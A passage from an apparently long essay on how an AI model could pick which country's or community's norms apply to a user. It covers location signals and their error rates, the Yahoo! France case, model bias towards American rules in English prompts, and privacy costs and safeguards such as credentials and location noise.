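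| Resistance to manipulation | Strong | The user can't move someone else's home, although she can withhold what she knows about it |
| Membership | Mixed | The dealer belongs to the community, and the buyer at least chose to deal with him |
| Protection | Strong | A third party keeps the same protection wherever the user is |
| Data economy | Weak | The assistant needs a fact about someone who never agreed to give it |

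For content about other people, this factor should take priority in deciding how the assistant treats them, such as whether it names them or makes a realistic image of them. It does best on protection and resistance to manipulation, the two tests that matter most for such content. The venue still determines how much proof an accusation needs. If the user and the person affected live in the same country, that country's norms apply, even if the harm occurs elsewhere.

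When an assistant acts for a user, the place of the direct effect is usually a more useful connecting factor than anyone's home. If the assistant asks a Greek bank to reverse a payment or cancels a restaurant booking in Kyoto, the bank and the restaurant are easy to locate, and the people there have to deal with the result. The factor has no role in private content, or in advice until the user asks the assistant to turn the advice into a message to someone.

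## Finding out the facts, and how often the signals are wrong

An assistant knows which forum it is posting on and which company runs it, but it has to infer most other connecting facts. The camera buyer lives in Greece, but the assistant can observe only her Greek IP address, her card's billing address in Athens and her use of English. Even a well-chosen factor selects the wrong norms when the signal behind it is wrong.

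How often a signal is wrong depends on what the designer uses it to find out. While the buyer is visiting Kyoto, her IP address correctly indicates where she is but not where she lives, and the reverse is true of her billing address.

### Seven signals

| Signal | What it really shows | How it fails | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The country where the connection seems to join the internet | Satellite links, roaming phones and office networks can surface in another country | Use a VPN |
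| Device location | Where the phone or laptop is | It is missing if the user refuses access, and it doesn't show where she lives | Install an app that reports false coordinates |
| Billing address | The address on file for whoever pays | An employer or parent may pay, and people forget to update it | Use someone else's card, or invent an address if nobody checks |
| Account setting | The country someone once picked from a menu | People move and leave the setting alone | Pick another country |
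| Prompt language | A language the user can write | Many people write in a language that is not the main one where they live | Write in another language, or use a translator |
| The user's own statement | What she is willing to say about herself | She may misunderstand the question | Lie |
| Verified credential | A fact that an issuer recorded on a certain date | A passport proves nationality but not residence, and an address may be out of date | Borrow or forge a document |

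The IP address and the device's own location reading are the natural signals of where the user is. The billing address and account setting are better evidence of habitual residence because they don't change when she travels. Only her own statement can establish a community she wants to declare. None of the seven signals is about the dealer, and even the address on his receipt may belong to a warehouse.

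Several signals that agree are sometimes no better than one. If an operator fills in the account's country from the IP address at sign-up, the two will match even when both are wrong.

Credentials are harder to fake than statements, but people get round them too. A trade body for age-check companies told Ofcom, the British regulator, about fake driving licences generated online (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). It added that such tricks usually work only where a service has weakened its safeguards. Borrowing a real document is simpler. In BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the UK government, the most common way for children to pass as older was to give a false date of birth (45 per cent), while 11 per cent used the ID of a parent or other relative. This evidence concerns age, but proof of residence could also be faked or borrowed.

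### The Yahoo! case

A French court had to decide in 2000 how good such signals need to be. The French Union of Jewish Students and another association had sued Yahoo! because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. In May the court ordered the company to make access from France impossible. Yahoo! replied that no technology could do this, and the court appointed three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

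The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' findings. An association of French internet providers told the experts that 20.57 per cent of connections went through providers whose addresses could not be identified as French, which left about 79 per cent. A survey had found that 87 per cent of people who went online from home used one of the association's members. Multiplying the two gives 69 per cent, close to the experts' estimate that a site could correctly locate some 70 per cent of users in France. The calculation assumes that no customer of a non-member could be located, which is too pessimistic, but it also leaves out offices, where the method often failed because large companies routed staff through private networks that joined the internet elsewhere. The method also placed French customers of the provider AOL in Virginia.

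Laurie and Wallon proposed a second step for users whose address was ambiguous. Yahoo! would ask them to declare their nationality on their honour and store the answer in a cookie, a small file on the user's computer. Laurie and Wallon estimated that the two steps together would achieve a success rate "approaching 90%". The order doesn't show how they calculated this figure, but it appears to attribute about 20 of the 30 percentage points missed by the first step to multinational providers such as AOL. The estimate therefore fits if those providers' customers answered honestly and people who had deliberately hidden their address did not.

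Cerf objected to the proposal, pointing out that users can lie, that a site that can't tell who is French would have to question visitors from everywhere, and that some would see the question as an invasion of privacy. The judge answered that Cerf had accepted the report's figures at the hearing, and that Yahoo! was already showing French advertisements to visitors from France. On 20 November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day it failed to do so.

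The experts estimated how many people in France a site would recognise, but not how many people elsewhere it would wrongly place there. A cascade needs both figures, because either kind of error applies the wrong norms to someone. The experts also proposed asking users their nationality, although the court's order concerned access from French territory. The judge treated declaring a nationality as equivalent to declaring a location, but a French woman living in Athens could answer truthfully and still be counted as being in France. An assistant that needs to know where someone lives should therefore ask where they live.

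The judge suggested that Yahoo! could check where the seller was to deliver the goods and stop deliveries to France. The delivery address seems a better signal than the answer to the experts' question, because a buyer can easily lie about her nationality, but if she gives a false address, the parcel goes to the wrong place. An assistant that books a table or orders a repair gets the same kind of evidence, because the user needs the address to be right.

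### IP addresses in 2026

Locating ordinary connections has become much more accurate. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They knew the true positions because the connections came from measuring devices whose hosts report the devices' locations, and from schools with recorded GPS coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country.

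The mistakes are concentrated in certain places, so the average error rate is a poor guide for some users. Two of the databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, so a designer with customers in Fiji needs the error rate for that country. Others placed users just across a border, for example in France instead of Germany.

The databases are much less accurate below the country level. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile ones. In Africa, about two thirds or more of the observations were over 100 kilometres off, depending on the database, compared with 9 to 20 per cent in Europe. Most of the mobile data came from schools in poorer countries, so the mobile median may overstate the error for a phone in Manhattan. But even on fixed networks, at least one observation in ten was off by hundreds of kilometres. An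 IP address is therefore weak evidence that a Utah statute applies, and it can't reliably show when the teenager on the train has crossed from New Jersey into New York.

*Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) reports a less favourable figure. It compared the locations listed in databases with locations estimated from how long data takes to travel. The two disagreed about the country for roughly 1,900 addresses, or 30 per cent of those the researchers corrected. The researchers had already flagged these addresses as anomalous, so the overall error rate could still be under 1 per cent. The result suggests that when an address looks odd, the listed country is often wrong.

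Nabi and colleagues also removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, to exclude VPNs and shared connections. Their figure therefore describes people who stay in one place and don't hide their location.

### People who appear to be elsewhere

On 25 July 2025, British law began to require age checks on many sites, which people could avoid by using a VPN. Ofcom estimates that the number of people in the UK using a VPN app each day rose from 1.2 million before that date to 2.2 million, and says the higher level has lasted. An older Ofcom series, which BMG Research quotes, rose to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier. Both series show a jump, but only the newer one suggests that it lasted.

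The newer figure is about 3 per cent of the UK's population, and it leaves out VPNs on computers. VPNs may well make more British users appear to be in the wrong country than database errors do, but the comparison is rough, because some VPN users will have chosen a British server and few stay connected all day.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and found that 10 per cent had got past an age check by changing their apparent location. Children who had used a VPN more often wanted to keep their activity private (30 per cent) than to reach age-restricted sites (22 per cent), and 13 per cent had no particular reason or simply left it on. A quarter of parents reported a VPN in the household, and a third of those had set it up on the Wi-Fi for every device, so a child in such a home can appear to be abroad without having done anything.

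Few sites try to detect VPN use. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes a test of 154 adult websites through two commercial VPN services, from places where the law doesn't require age checks. Only one site blocked both services, and it still accepted connections from the kind of cloud data centres that VPN companies use. Two others checked everyone's age regardless of location. A British teenager could open the remaining 151 by connecting through a server in a country that doesn't require age checks. Sites lose visitors when they check ages, so they have little reason to look hard for VPN use. The result is therefore better evidence of what sites do than of what detection could achieve.

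An assistant that recognises a VPN address should treat the user's country as unknown, and can turn to another signal or to the next factor. It should not assume the server's country, because that would reward evasion, or that the user is hiding something, which would be unfair to the many who want privacy. It should also expect more evasion where a norm stops people from doing what they want, so if 3 per cent of all users hide their country, the share may be far higher among those who would otherwise face a restriction.

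### Language as an unchosen connecting factor

When nothing specifies which country a question concerns, a model often answers for one based on the question's language. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that didn't name a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China. Each model answered under three conditions: with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer.

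This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled each one by hand without knowing which model had written it. The labels recorded whether an answer relied on the rules of the United States, China, another country or several countries, or only on general principles. A separate label covered refusals and off-topic answers.

When the models had to give one answer, they gave American rules for 74.5 per cent of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3 per cent of the Chinese prompts.

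| System prompt | Models developed in | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | United States | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None | China | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Helpful and concise | United States | 30.0% | 44.6% |
| Helpful and concise | China | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| One answer only | United States | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| One answer only | China | 81.1% | 46.1% |

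The developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern. When only one answer was allowed, the Chinese models applied American rules to English prompts more often than the American models did. All seven models leaned towards China when the prompt was in Chinese. Most of the remaining Chinese-language answers were general rather than specific to another country. When the models did pick a single country for a Chinese prompt, the American models picked China 98.6 per cent of the time and the Chinese models 87.4 per cent.

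In effect, the language of the prompt served as the connecting factor, even though none of the three system prompts mentioned a country. Three of the seven models showed the same tendency when run locally, where a provider can't add hidden instructions, as companies sometimes do with the models they serve. The most likely source is training data in which English terms such as "income tax" appear mostly near American institutions, though Wang and Suresh stress that their audit can't identify the cause.

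Language would be a poor factor even if someone had chosen it. People in dozens of countries use English daily, and Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI-generated tax advice based on American rules. If the camera buyer asks in English how to get her money back, the answer may describe American consumer law, although neither she, the dealer nor the operator is American. Because nobody announced the rule, she can't see it or object to it.

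When a cascade finds no answer, the model will often default to a particular country, so the software should explicitly tell the model which community was selected every time. Operators should also be careful about instructing the model to be decisive. The American models relied on a single country in 38 per cent of answers with the helpful prompt and in 76 per cent when they had to give one answer, although they had no more information about the user.

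The audit is limited to two languages, each with one dominant country, and results might differ for Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly don't, so the script may have contributed to the result. One person labelled nearly all the answers, and a second coder relabelled 150 and agreed on 125, a kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Disagreement on one answer in six is not trivial, but the gaps between the languages are much larger. The prompts were also bare phrases about public rules, not conversations about manners.

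The audit also doesn't give an error rate, because it had no real users whose homes could be compared with the answers. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately AI systems determine the jurisdiction. An operator could run one by recruiting users whose residence it knows, giving the assistant only the usual signals, and counting the mistakes in each country.

### When to ask

Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask where the user is, or state which country its answer covers, when the question depends on it. They also warn that frequent questions are tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. A designer can weigh these considerations with a simple rule. The assistant should ask if

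(error when guessing − error when asking) × cost of a wrong norm > cost of the question.

The rule follows from comparing the average harm from guessing with the average harm from asking. For guessing, this is the error rate multiplied by the harm of applying the wrong norm. For asking, it is the lower error rate that remains after an answer, multiplied by the same harm, plus the burden of the question.

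Suppose the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time when it guesses and 3 per cent of the time when it asks, since some people misread the question or lie. Suppose also that the annoyance of being asked counts as 0.5 units of harm. (All these figures are invented.) If the buyer wants to post the warning, applying the wrong norm might do 20 units of harm. Asking then prevents an average of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 units, which is more than 0.5, so the assistant asks. If she wants help with a private note, the wrong norm might do only 1 unit of harm. Asking would prevent an average of 0.07 units, so the assistant guesses. The two choices are equally good when the wrong norm would do about 7 units of harm.

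The error rate for guessing should be the rate for this particular user, given her signals. If her IP address, billing address and account setting are independent and all point to Greece, the assistant's guess may be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and replacing it with an answer that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would increase the error. The French experts followed the same logic when they planned to question only people with ambiguous addresses. If a VPN hides the user's country and the guess is right only half the time, asking reduces the expected harm by 0.47 times the harm of applying the wrong norm, which justifies a question about almost anything that matters.

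Applying the wrong norm can harm people other than the user. The question annoys the buyer, but the dealer bears most of the harm if the post humiliates him, so an operator that measures only its customers' satisfaction will ask too seldom. If the norms of every plausible country agree on the point, choosing the wrong country does no harm, and the assistant has no reason to ask which one applies.

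Asking works badly when the user gains from a false answer. If she knows that the dealer's home decides whether she may name him, she may pick a convenient country when asked where he lives. The assistant may then be wrong more often after asking than if it had guessed, in which case, under the rule, it should not ask, whatever the stakes. The receipt is better evidence, and if there is none, the assistant should move to the next factor.

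Stating the assumption is often a good compromise. Suppose naming the country carries a penalty of 0.05 and prompts enough corrections to halve the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. If applying a wrong norm carries a penalty of 5, the average penalty is 0.5 for guessing silently, 0.65 for asking and 0.3 for stating the assumption. Stating the assumption works for advice and drafts, which the user can correct before anyone else sees them, but not for a warning already posted on the forum.

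Asking a question is also less of a burden when the assistant can reuse the answer. If it asks once where the buyer lives and uses the answer in 100 conversations, the burden is 0.005 per conversation, which makes asking worthwhile even for the private note. The operator then has to keep a record of where she lives.

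## What establishing the facts costs in privacy

The connecting factor determines how much an operator has to learn, and about whom. Few people would mind if an operator recorded that the camera buyer lives in Greece, but more would mind if it recorded that she is Jewish. The dealer might object to any record about him, since he has never used the assistant. The table ranks the candidates from least to most intrusive.

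| Connecting factor | What the operator has to learn | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's home | Nothing | Nobody |
| Venue | Nothing beyond the name of the forum or service | Nobody |
| Place where an action takes effect | Where the bank or restaurant is, which the task usually reveals | Usually a business |
| User's location | A country, or a record of movements if the assistant has a memory | The user |
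| Habitual residence | A country that stays on file; under a court's full test, also her job, bank and children | The user |
| Declared community | Often a religion or an ethnic group | The user |
| Home of the person affected | A country, sometimes an address | Someone who never agreed to be looked up |

### Why the factors that fit best tend to cost most

A connecting factor based on people can adapt to their differences only by distinguishing between them. Using the operator's home puts every user in the same group, so it requires no data about them, but it also applies the same norms to everyone. Habitual residence sorts users into about 200 countries. A declared community can distinguish between two sisters who share a flat, but the information that lets the assistant treat them differently also lets anyone who sees the file tell them apart.

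The venue is an exception. It fits well and costs the user nothing, because its norms apply to every member alike.

Bits measure how finely a fact separates people. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts a group in half. If N people are alive and n of them share a fact, learning that fact reveals

log₂(N / n) bits.

With 8.2 billion people alive, singling out one of them takes about 33 bits. The populations below are rounded.

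| Fact | People who share it | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in India | 1.46 billion | 2.5 |
| Lives in Greece | 10.4 million | 9.6 |
| Lives in Estonia | 1.37 million | 12.5 |
| Lives in Greece and is Jewish | About 5,000 | 20.6 |
| Is one particular person | 1 | 32.9 |

An Estonian who names their country reveals five times as many bits of identifying information as an Indian who does the same. Asking about religion widens the gap. About one Indian in seven is Muslim, so a Muslim in India reveals another 2.8 bits by stating their religion. A Greek woman who says she is Orthodox reveals almost nothing more, because most Greeks are, but a Jewish woman in Greece reveals another 11 bits, and her age and town might then be enough to identify her.

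Bits should often be counted from a smaller group than the world's population. If a company has 5,000 users and only one of them lives in Estonia, her country alone identifies her to anyone with the customer list. Bits also measure only how easy someone is to find, not how much harm could follow. Membership in a church of ten million people reveals fewer than ten bits, but if her government has banned the church, disclosing it could send her to prison.

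### What European law permits

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose (text as reproduced by the Carter Center). An operator can justify asking users for their country if the answer changes what the assistant does, but it would struggle to justify asking every new user for their religion just because some might one day want help with a fast.

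Under Article 11 (*Chapter II Principles*), a company that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to collect extra data solely to comply with the regulation. An operator with anonymous users therefore doesn't have to find out who they are in case one of them asks to see her data. But the rights to see, correct and erase data generally don't apply to her unless she supplies enough information to identify herself. Article 11 also doesn't exempt the operator from other laws, so if a New York statute protects users in New York, the operator still has to find out which users are there.

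Article 9 gives special protection to data that reveal religious beliefs, racial or ethnic origin and a few other sensitive traits. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data from which a sensitive trait can be deduced. The case came from Lithuania, where, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, people who received public funds had to declare their interests and those of a spouse or partner, and the declarations went online. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a partner's name can allow readers to deduce someone's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the court's test, which is whether data are "liable indirectly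 to reveal sensitive information" about a person.

Under the ruling, an operator that stores "no pork or shellfish" instead of "Jewish" still holds religious data, because anyone can deduce the religion from the dietary rule. A country of residence probably falls outside Article 9, since people of many origins and faiths live in most countries.

A user who declares her community can consent to the use of that information at the same time, but the dealer can't because he isn't part of the conversation. Unless he has plainly made his religion public himself, which is another exception, an operator has little legal basis for finding it out in order to set the tone of a complaint about him.

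The EU is revising these rules. Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, reports that the Commission's final proposal of November 2025 dropped the idea of changing what counts as sensitive data. The member states agreed on their own position in October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The EU institutions will negotiate next, so the text could still change.

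### What a model can infer from text

Instead of asking users where they come from, an operator could have the model guess. In the method described in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), someone places a text between two instructions, and the model returns a guess for each trait, such as age or location. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks, credits Staab and others (2023) with showing that a model can derive location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. It also found that only 5.8 per cent of the published work it reviewed dealt with this kind of inference.

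*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea). Together these details point to Qatar, though the person never names a country. The person also remembers coming home from school in 2010, which reveals their approximate age.

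In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well a language model could guess people's traits from real conversations. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, first removed messages in which people described themselves outright. It then guessed each person's traits from the remaining messages, starting with the first 5 per cent of the history and adding more in steps.

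For country, the model scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of people it found (1 is perfect). Guessing India for everybody would have scored 0.26. In at least half of the cases where the model settled on the right country, it needed only the first 5 per cent of the history. It correctly placed 95 per cent of the Indians, 81 per cent of the Brazilians and 75 per cent of the Nigerians, but only 53 per cent of the Pakistanis. In one set of predictions, 113 of the 124 guesses outside the four countries were the United States or the United Kingdom. The model often cited fluent English or technical skill as a sign that someone lived in the West.

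An operator that relied on this method would expose nearly all its Indian users and apply foreign norms to about half its Pakistani users. The country figure may be somewhat inflated. The filter checked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not place, so some remaining messages may have named a city.

When inferring religion for 212 of the Indian participants, the model scored 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. Just under 80 per cent of India's population was Hindu at the 2011 census. If the sample was similar, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also have scored about 0.71. The YouTube result is therefore better evidence than the ChatGPT result that ordinary activity reveals religion.

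*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a similar bias towards English-speaking countries when models had to guess a writer's native language from a text's title and abstract. Despite instructions not to treat fluency alone as evidence of a native speaker, models without special training frequently answered American or British English and recognised almost no speakers of the other languages.

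Deleting names from a text doesn't prevent this kind of inference. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), automatic tools help remove the names of people and cities but are much less effective when a landmark reveals the city, and users who edit by hand find the work tedious.

### What a model can infer from photographs

If the buyer uploads a photo of her empty doorstep to show that no parcel came, the model may be able to work out where the doorstep is. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). Accuracy was poor on generic street views but reached 61 per cent on images like those people post on social media. *GeoShield* (2025) cites another study in which OpenAI's o3 located images to street level in 60 per cent of cases.

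In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, with no famous landmarks or location data. They had a model list the clues in each picture, such as signs, plants and road markings, then narrow down the location from country to street with the help of web searches. Gemini-3-Flash came within 1 kilometre for 25.7 per cent of the photographs and within 25 kilometres for 58.5 per cent. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 17.0 and 48.4 per cent. Each photograph cost less than 20 US cents to analyse.

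The "country-level" figures in this research are less useful for a connecting factor. Shi and colleagues count a guess as right at country level if it falls within 750 kilometres, and GPT-5-mini achieved this for 78.7 per cent of the photographs. By that measure, a guess of Athens would be right for a photograph taken in Sofia, Tirana or Istanbul. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports 98.5 per cent at the same distance for a specialised model, GeoCLIP, but its test photographs all come from California, where every location is within 750 kilometres of Fresno, so a program that always answered "Fresno" would have scored 100 per cent.

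Photographs are therefore more useful for finding someone's neighbourhood than for deciding which country's norms apply. The buyer sent hers to show that a parcel was missing, and the assistant shouldn't use it to find out where she lives when it could ask her.

### Ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to use coarse location. The operator converts the IP address to a country and deletes the address. This still reveals the user's country, which narrows down who they are considerably if the country is small. The operator could merge Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into one region of about six million people, which would reduce the identifying information revealed about an Estonian user from 12.5 bits to 10.4, but only for norms that all three countries share.

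The user's phone can also do the work itself:

1. It downloads the cascade and a short description of each community's norms.
2. It establishes the connecting facts from its own location and settings.
3. It runs the cascade and selects a community.
4. If the model runs on the phone, nothing leaves it. If the model runs on a server, the phone sends only the norm that the task requires.

For the camera complaint, the phone would send "no private complaint needed first" instead of "Greece". If half the world lived under each version of that norm, the message would reveal one bit instead of 9.6. But after about ten unrelated answers of this kind from one account, the server could narrow the user down to a group the size of Greece's population.

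A user's own declaration reveals only what she chooses to say, which can be as little as "Europe". The operator then has a record of her answer but no proof that it is true.

#### A credential that proves one fact

Some purposes need proof, and a digital credential can supply it without revealing everything on an identity card. For example, the buyer's wallet app may have to show that she is resident in Greece.

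1. The Greek state checks its register. It scrambles each fact about her separately, using a different random number for each, and signs the list of scrambled values.
2. The wallet stores the facts, the random numbers and the signed list.
3. The operator asks only for her country of residence.
4. The wallet sends that fact, its random number and the signed list. Her name and date of birth stay scrambled.
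5. The operator scrambles the fact in the same way and checks that the result is on the list.

The operator learns her country with much more certainty than a declaration would give. The signed list is also a risk, because two services that receive the same list can tell they have the same customer. A wallet can avoid this by using a fresh list each time, but the state could still recognise her if a service passed a list back to it.

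A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the wallet never shows the signed list. Instead, the wallet performs a calculation that succeeds only if it holds a list with a valid signature and "Greece" in the right field. The service supplies a new random number for every calculation, so nobody can reuse an old proof. Two proofs from one wallet also contain nothing that links them. Each proof reveals nothing about the document except that the statement is true, and the statement can be broader, such as residence in one of five countries. But the proof doesn't hide the user's IP address or show that the person holding the phone owns it. It also protects the user very little if she then tells the assistant about her street.

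#### The European wallet

The EU wants every member state to offer its residents a wallet of this kind by 24 December 2026. In mid-September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Germany's wallet will launch on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026). In early December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, and the Commission was still developing the certification requirements (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the September count, unless wallets already in use still lack certification.

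Even a finished wallet may not show where its user lives, because the EU's 2024 technical rules require its core identity data to include nationality but make country of residence optional. A designer who relied on whatever data was available would end up using nationality as the connecting factor. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the European scheme targets citizens rather than AI agents, so an agent working overnight might have to wait until its user woke up and approved the request. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026).

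#### Deliberate noise

If a service wants coordinates, the phone can send false ones that are roughly right. The standard guarantee, which Andrés and colleagues proposed in 2013, is called geo-indistinguishability. Let K(x) be the position that the phone reports when the user is really at x. For any two real positions x and x′, and any set S of possible reports,

P(K(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × P(K(x′) ∈ S).

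Here d is the distance between the two real positions, and ε sets the amount of privacy, with a smaller ε giving more privacy. With ε = 0.2 per kilometre, a report is at most 1.22 times as likely to come from one house as from another a kilometre away, so it hardly helps a stalker choose between them. For two towns 50 kilometres apart, it can be up to about 22,000 times as likely to come from one as from the other, which is no protection in practice.

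To report a position, the phone picks a random direction and a random distance r, with probability density ε²·r·e^(−εr). The average distance is 2/ε, or 10 kilometres when ε = 0.2. If the phone sent a new false position every time the user opened the app at home, the errors would cancel out, and the average of 100 reports would typically lie about a kilometre from her door. The phone should therefore choose one false position for each place and keep using it.

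Adding noise to a user's location is poorly suited to selecting a country. If she is deep inside Greece, the noise hides her street but leaves no doubt about the country. If she lives 5 kilometres from a straight border, the false position falls in the neighbouring country about 24 per cent of the time, and the assistant follows the wrong norms. Noise works better for requests such as finding a restaurant in the area.

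Adding noise to coordinates does not hide where a photograph was taken, as Shi and colleagues point out. They tried a visual equivalent, in which a model edits a few clues so that the picture seems to come from somewhere else. The share of photographs that Gemini-3-Flash located within a kilometre fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. But GPT-5-mini still placed more than a third of the edited photographs within 750 kilometres of where they were taken.

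### Records, courts and governments

Users are unlikely to learn from a privacy policy what happens to their location. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied the privacy documents of 11 AI providers up to August 2025. The policies were about 54 per cent longer than those for traditional software, full of vague wording, and written for readers with a college education. OpenAI's June 2025 policy, for example, allowed the company to estimate a user's general area from the IP address, for security and to give more accurate answers, and to use the device's precise position if the user chose to share it. Users are better informed when the assistant tells them which country it has assumed at the point where that assumption matters.

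A connecting fact that the assistant needs for a minute can stay on file for years. Zaman and Garimella mention that companies keep chat logs under court orders, share them with researchers and prepare them for advertising. Users can't rely much on an operator's promise to delete a record once a judge has ordered it to keep everything, and a government that can compel the operator can also demand the record.

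The danger is greatest for people whose community a government persecutes. Dutch municipalities recorded each resident's religion before the Second World War for ordinary administrative reasons. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used those registers to find Jews, and about three quarters of the country's Jews did not survive the war. A government could use an AI company's list of declared communities in the same way, even if users had declared theirs for a reason as ordinary as getting better meal plans.

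A declared community should therefore stay on the user's device, or in storage that only she can unlock. The assistant can use it during a conversation and discard it afterwards. The operator also needs to avoid accidentally recreating the list in its logs. To check that the cascade works, the operator can count how often each rung supplied the answer without recording for whom. Outsiders then can't examine an individual decision unless the user keeps her own record of it and chooses to show them.

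### The cost of knowing too little

Protecting privacy also has drawbacks, mainly for people whom the defaults don't suit. Suppose a tenant in Lahore asks in English how much notice her landlord must give, and the operator has collected nothing about her. Given the link that Wang and Suresh found between language and country, she may get an answer based on American law, and she may lose her flat by relying on it. Article 5(1)(c) gives this objection some support, because it requires data to be adequate as well as limited.

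For residence, fit and privacy conflict less than they seem to. Asking the tenant which country she lives in would reveal about five bits of identifying information, since Pakistan has some 250 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and she can see why the assistant is asking. If the model instead inferred her country from her whole history, it would learn far more about her and, judging by the results for Pakistani users, get the country wrong about half the time.

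The conflict is harder to avoid for a declared community. An observant user who won't name her religion gets worse help with a fast or a funeral. Neither a credential nor a proof can change that, because the assistant has to know what she observes. She can decide whether better help is worth the risk of disclosure, and she can often state the relevant rule for a single task without letting the operator store it.

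The dealer has no such choice. If the assistant doesn't know where he lives, it can't apply his community's norms, so protecting his privacy may expose him to humiliation. Looking him up would solve the problem in this case. But users write about other people millions of times a day, and looking up everyone they mention to spare some of them a badly worded complaint would create a register of strangers' homes.

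## Ordering the factors and their fallbacks

An assistant that doesn't look up strangers often won't know where the dealer lives, so its designer has to decide in advance which factor it will use instead. No ready-made list of fallbacks exists for AI, but lawmakers have written such lists for defective products, divorce, family maintenance and digital assets. A designer can learn from what makes a court move from one factor to the next.

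### Defective products: two facts that must agree

Rome II, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), has a separate cascade for product liability in Article 5. Suppose a woman who lives in Greece buys a drill in Malta, and it injures her on holiday in Portugal. The maker is South Korean. A court tries three laws in this order:

1. Greek law, because she lives in Greece, if the drill was on the market there.
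2. Maltese law, because she acquired the drill in Malta, if it was on the market there.
3. Portuguese law, because the injury happened in Portugal, if the drill was on the market there.

If the maker's home were also Greece, Greek law would apply before the court considered these factors. If the maker could not reasonably foresee that such drills would be sold in the selected country, the law of the maker's home applies.

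Each rung needs two facts to point to the same country. This protects the injured person without surprising the maker, but it leaves a gap. If the maker sells the drill only in South Korea, and a Korean friend gives it to her in Malta, all three rungs fail. The foreseeability rule doesn't help, because as worded it only replaces a law that one of the rungs has already selected.

The wording is also awkward when the maker could foresee sales in Malta but not in Greece. Read literally, the article takes the court from Greek law straight to Korean law, the law of the maker's home. Von Hein, the critic of the European Parliament's draft on AI liability, thinks the court should try Malta next and turn to the maker's home only if no country meets the foreseeability condition. A designer should state for every condition whether failing it leads to the next factor or to the last.

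Von Hein calls the cascade "rather unwieldy" and finds its results not wholly convincing. More than a decade after it took effect, none of the member states in an older Hague convention on product liability had left it, so courts within the Union still used two different lists. He also points out that the place of damage is the first factor for ordinary accidents but the last for defective products. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the applicable law can therefore depend on whether the court sees a driving accident or a faulty product. An assistant has the same problem wherever two types of interaction have different cascades, for instance when a private draft becomes a post.

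### Divorce: facts that expire

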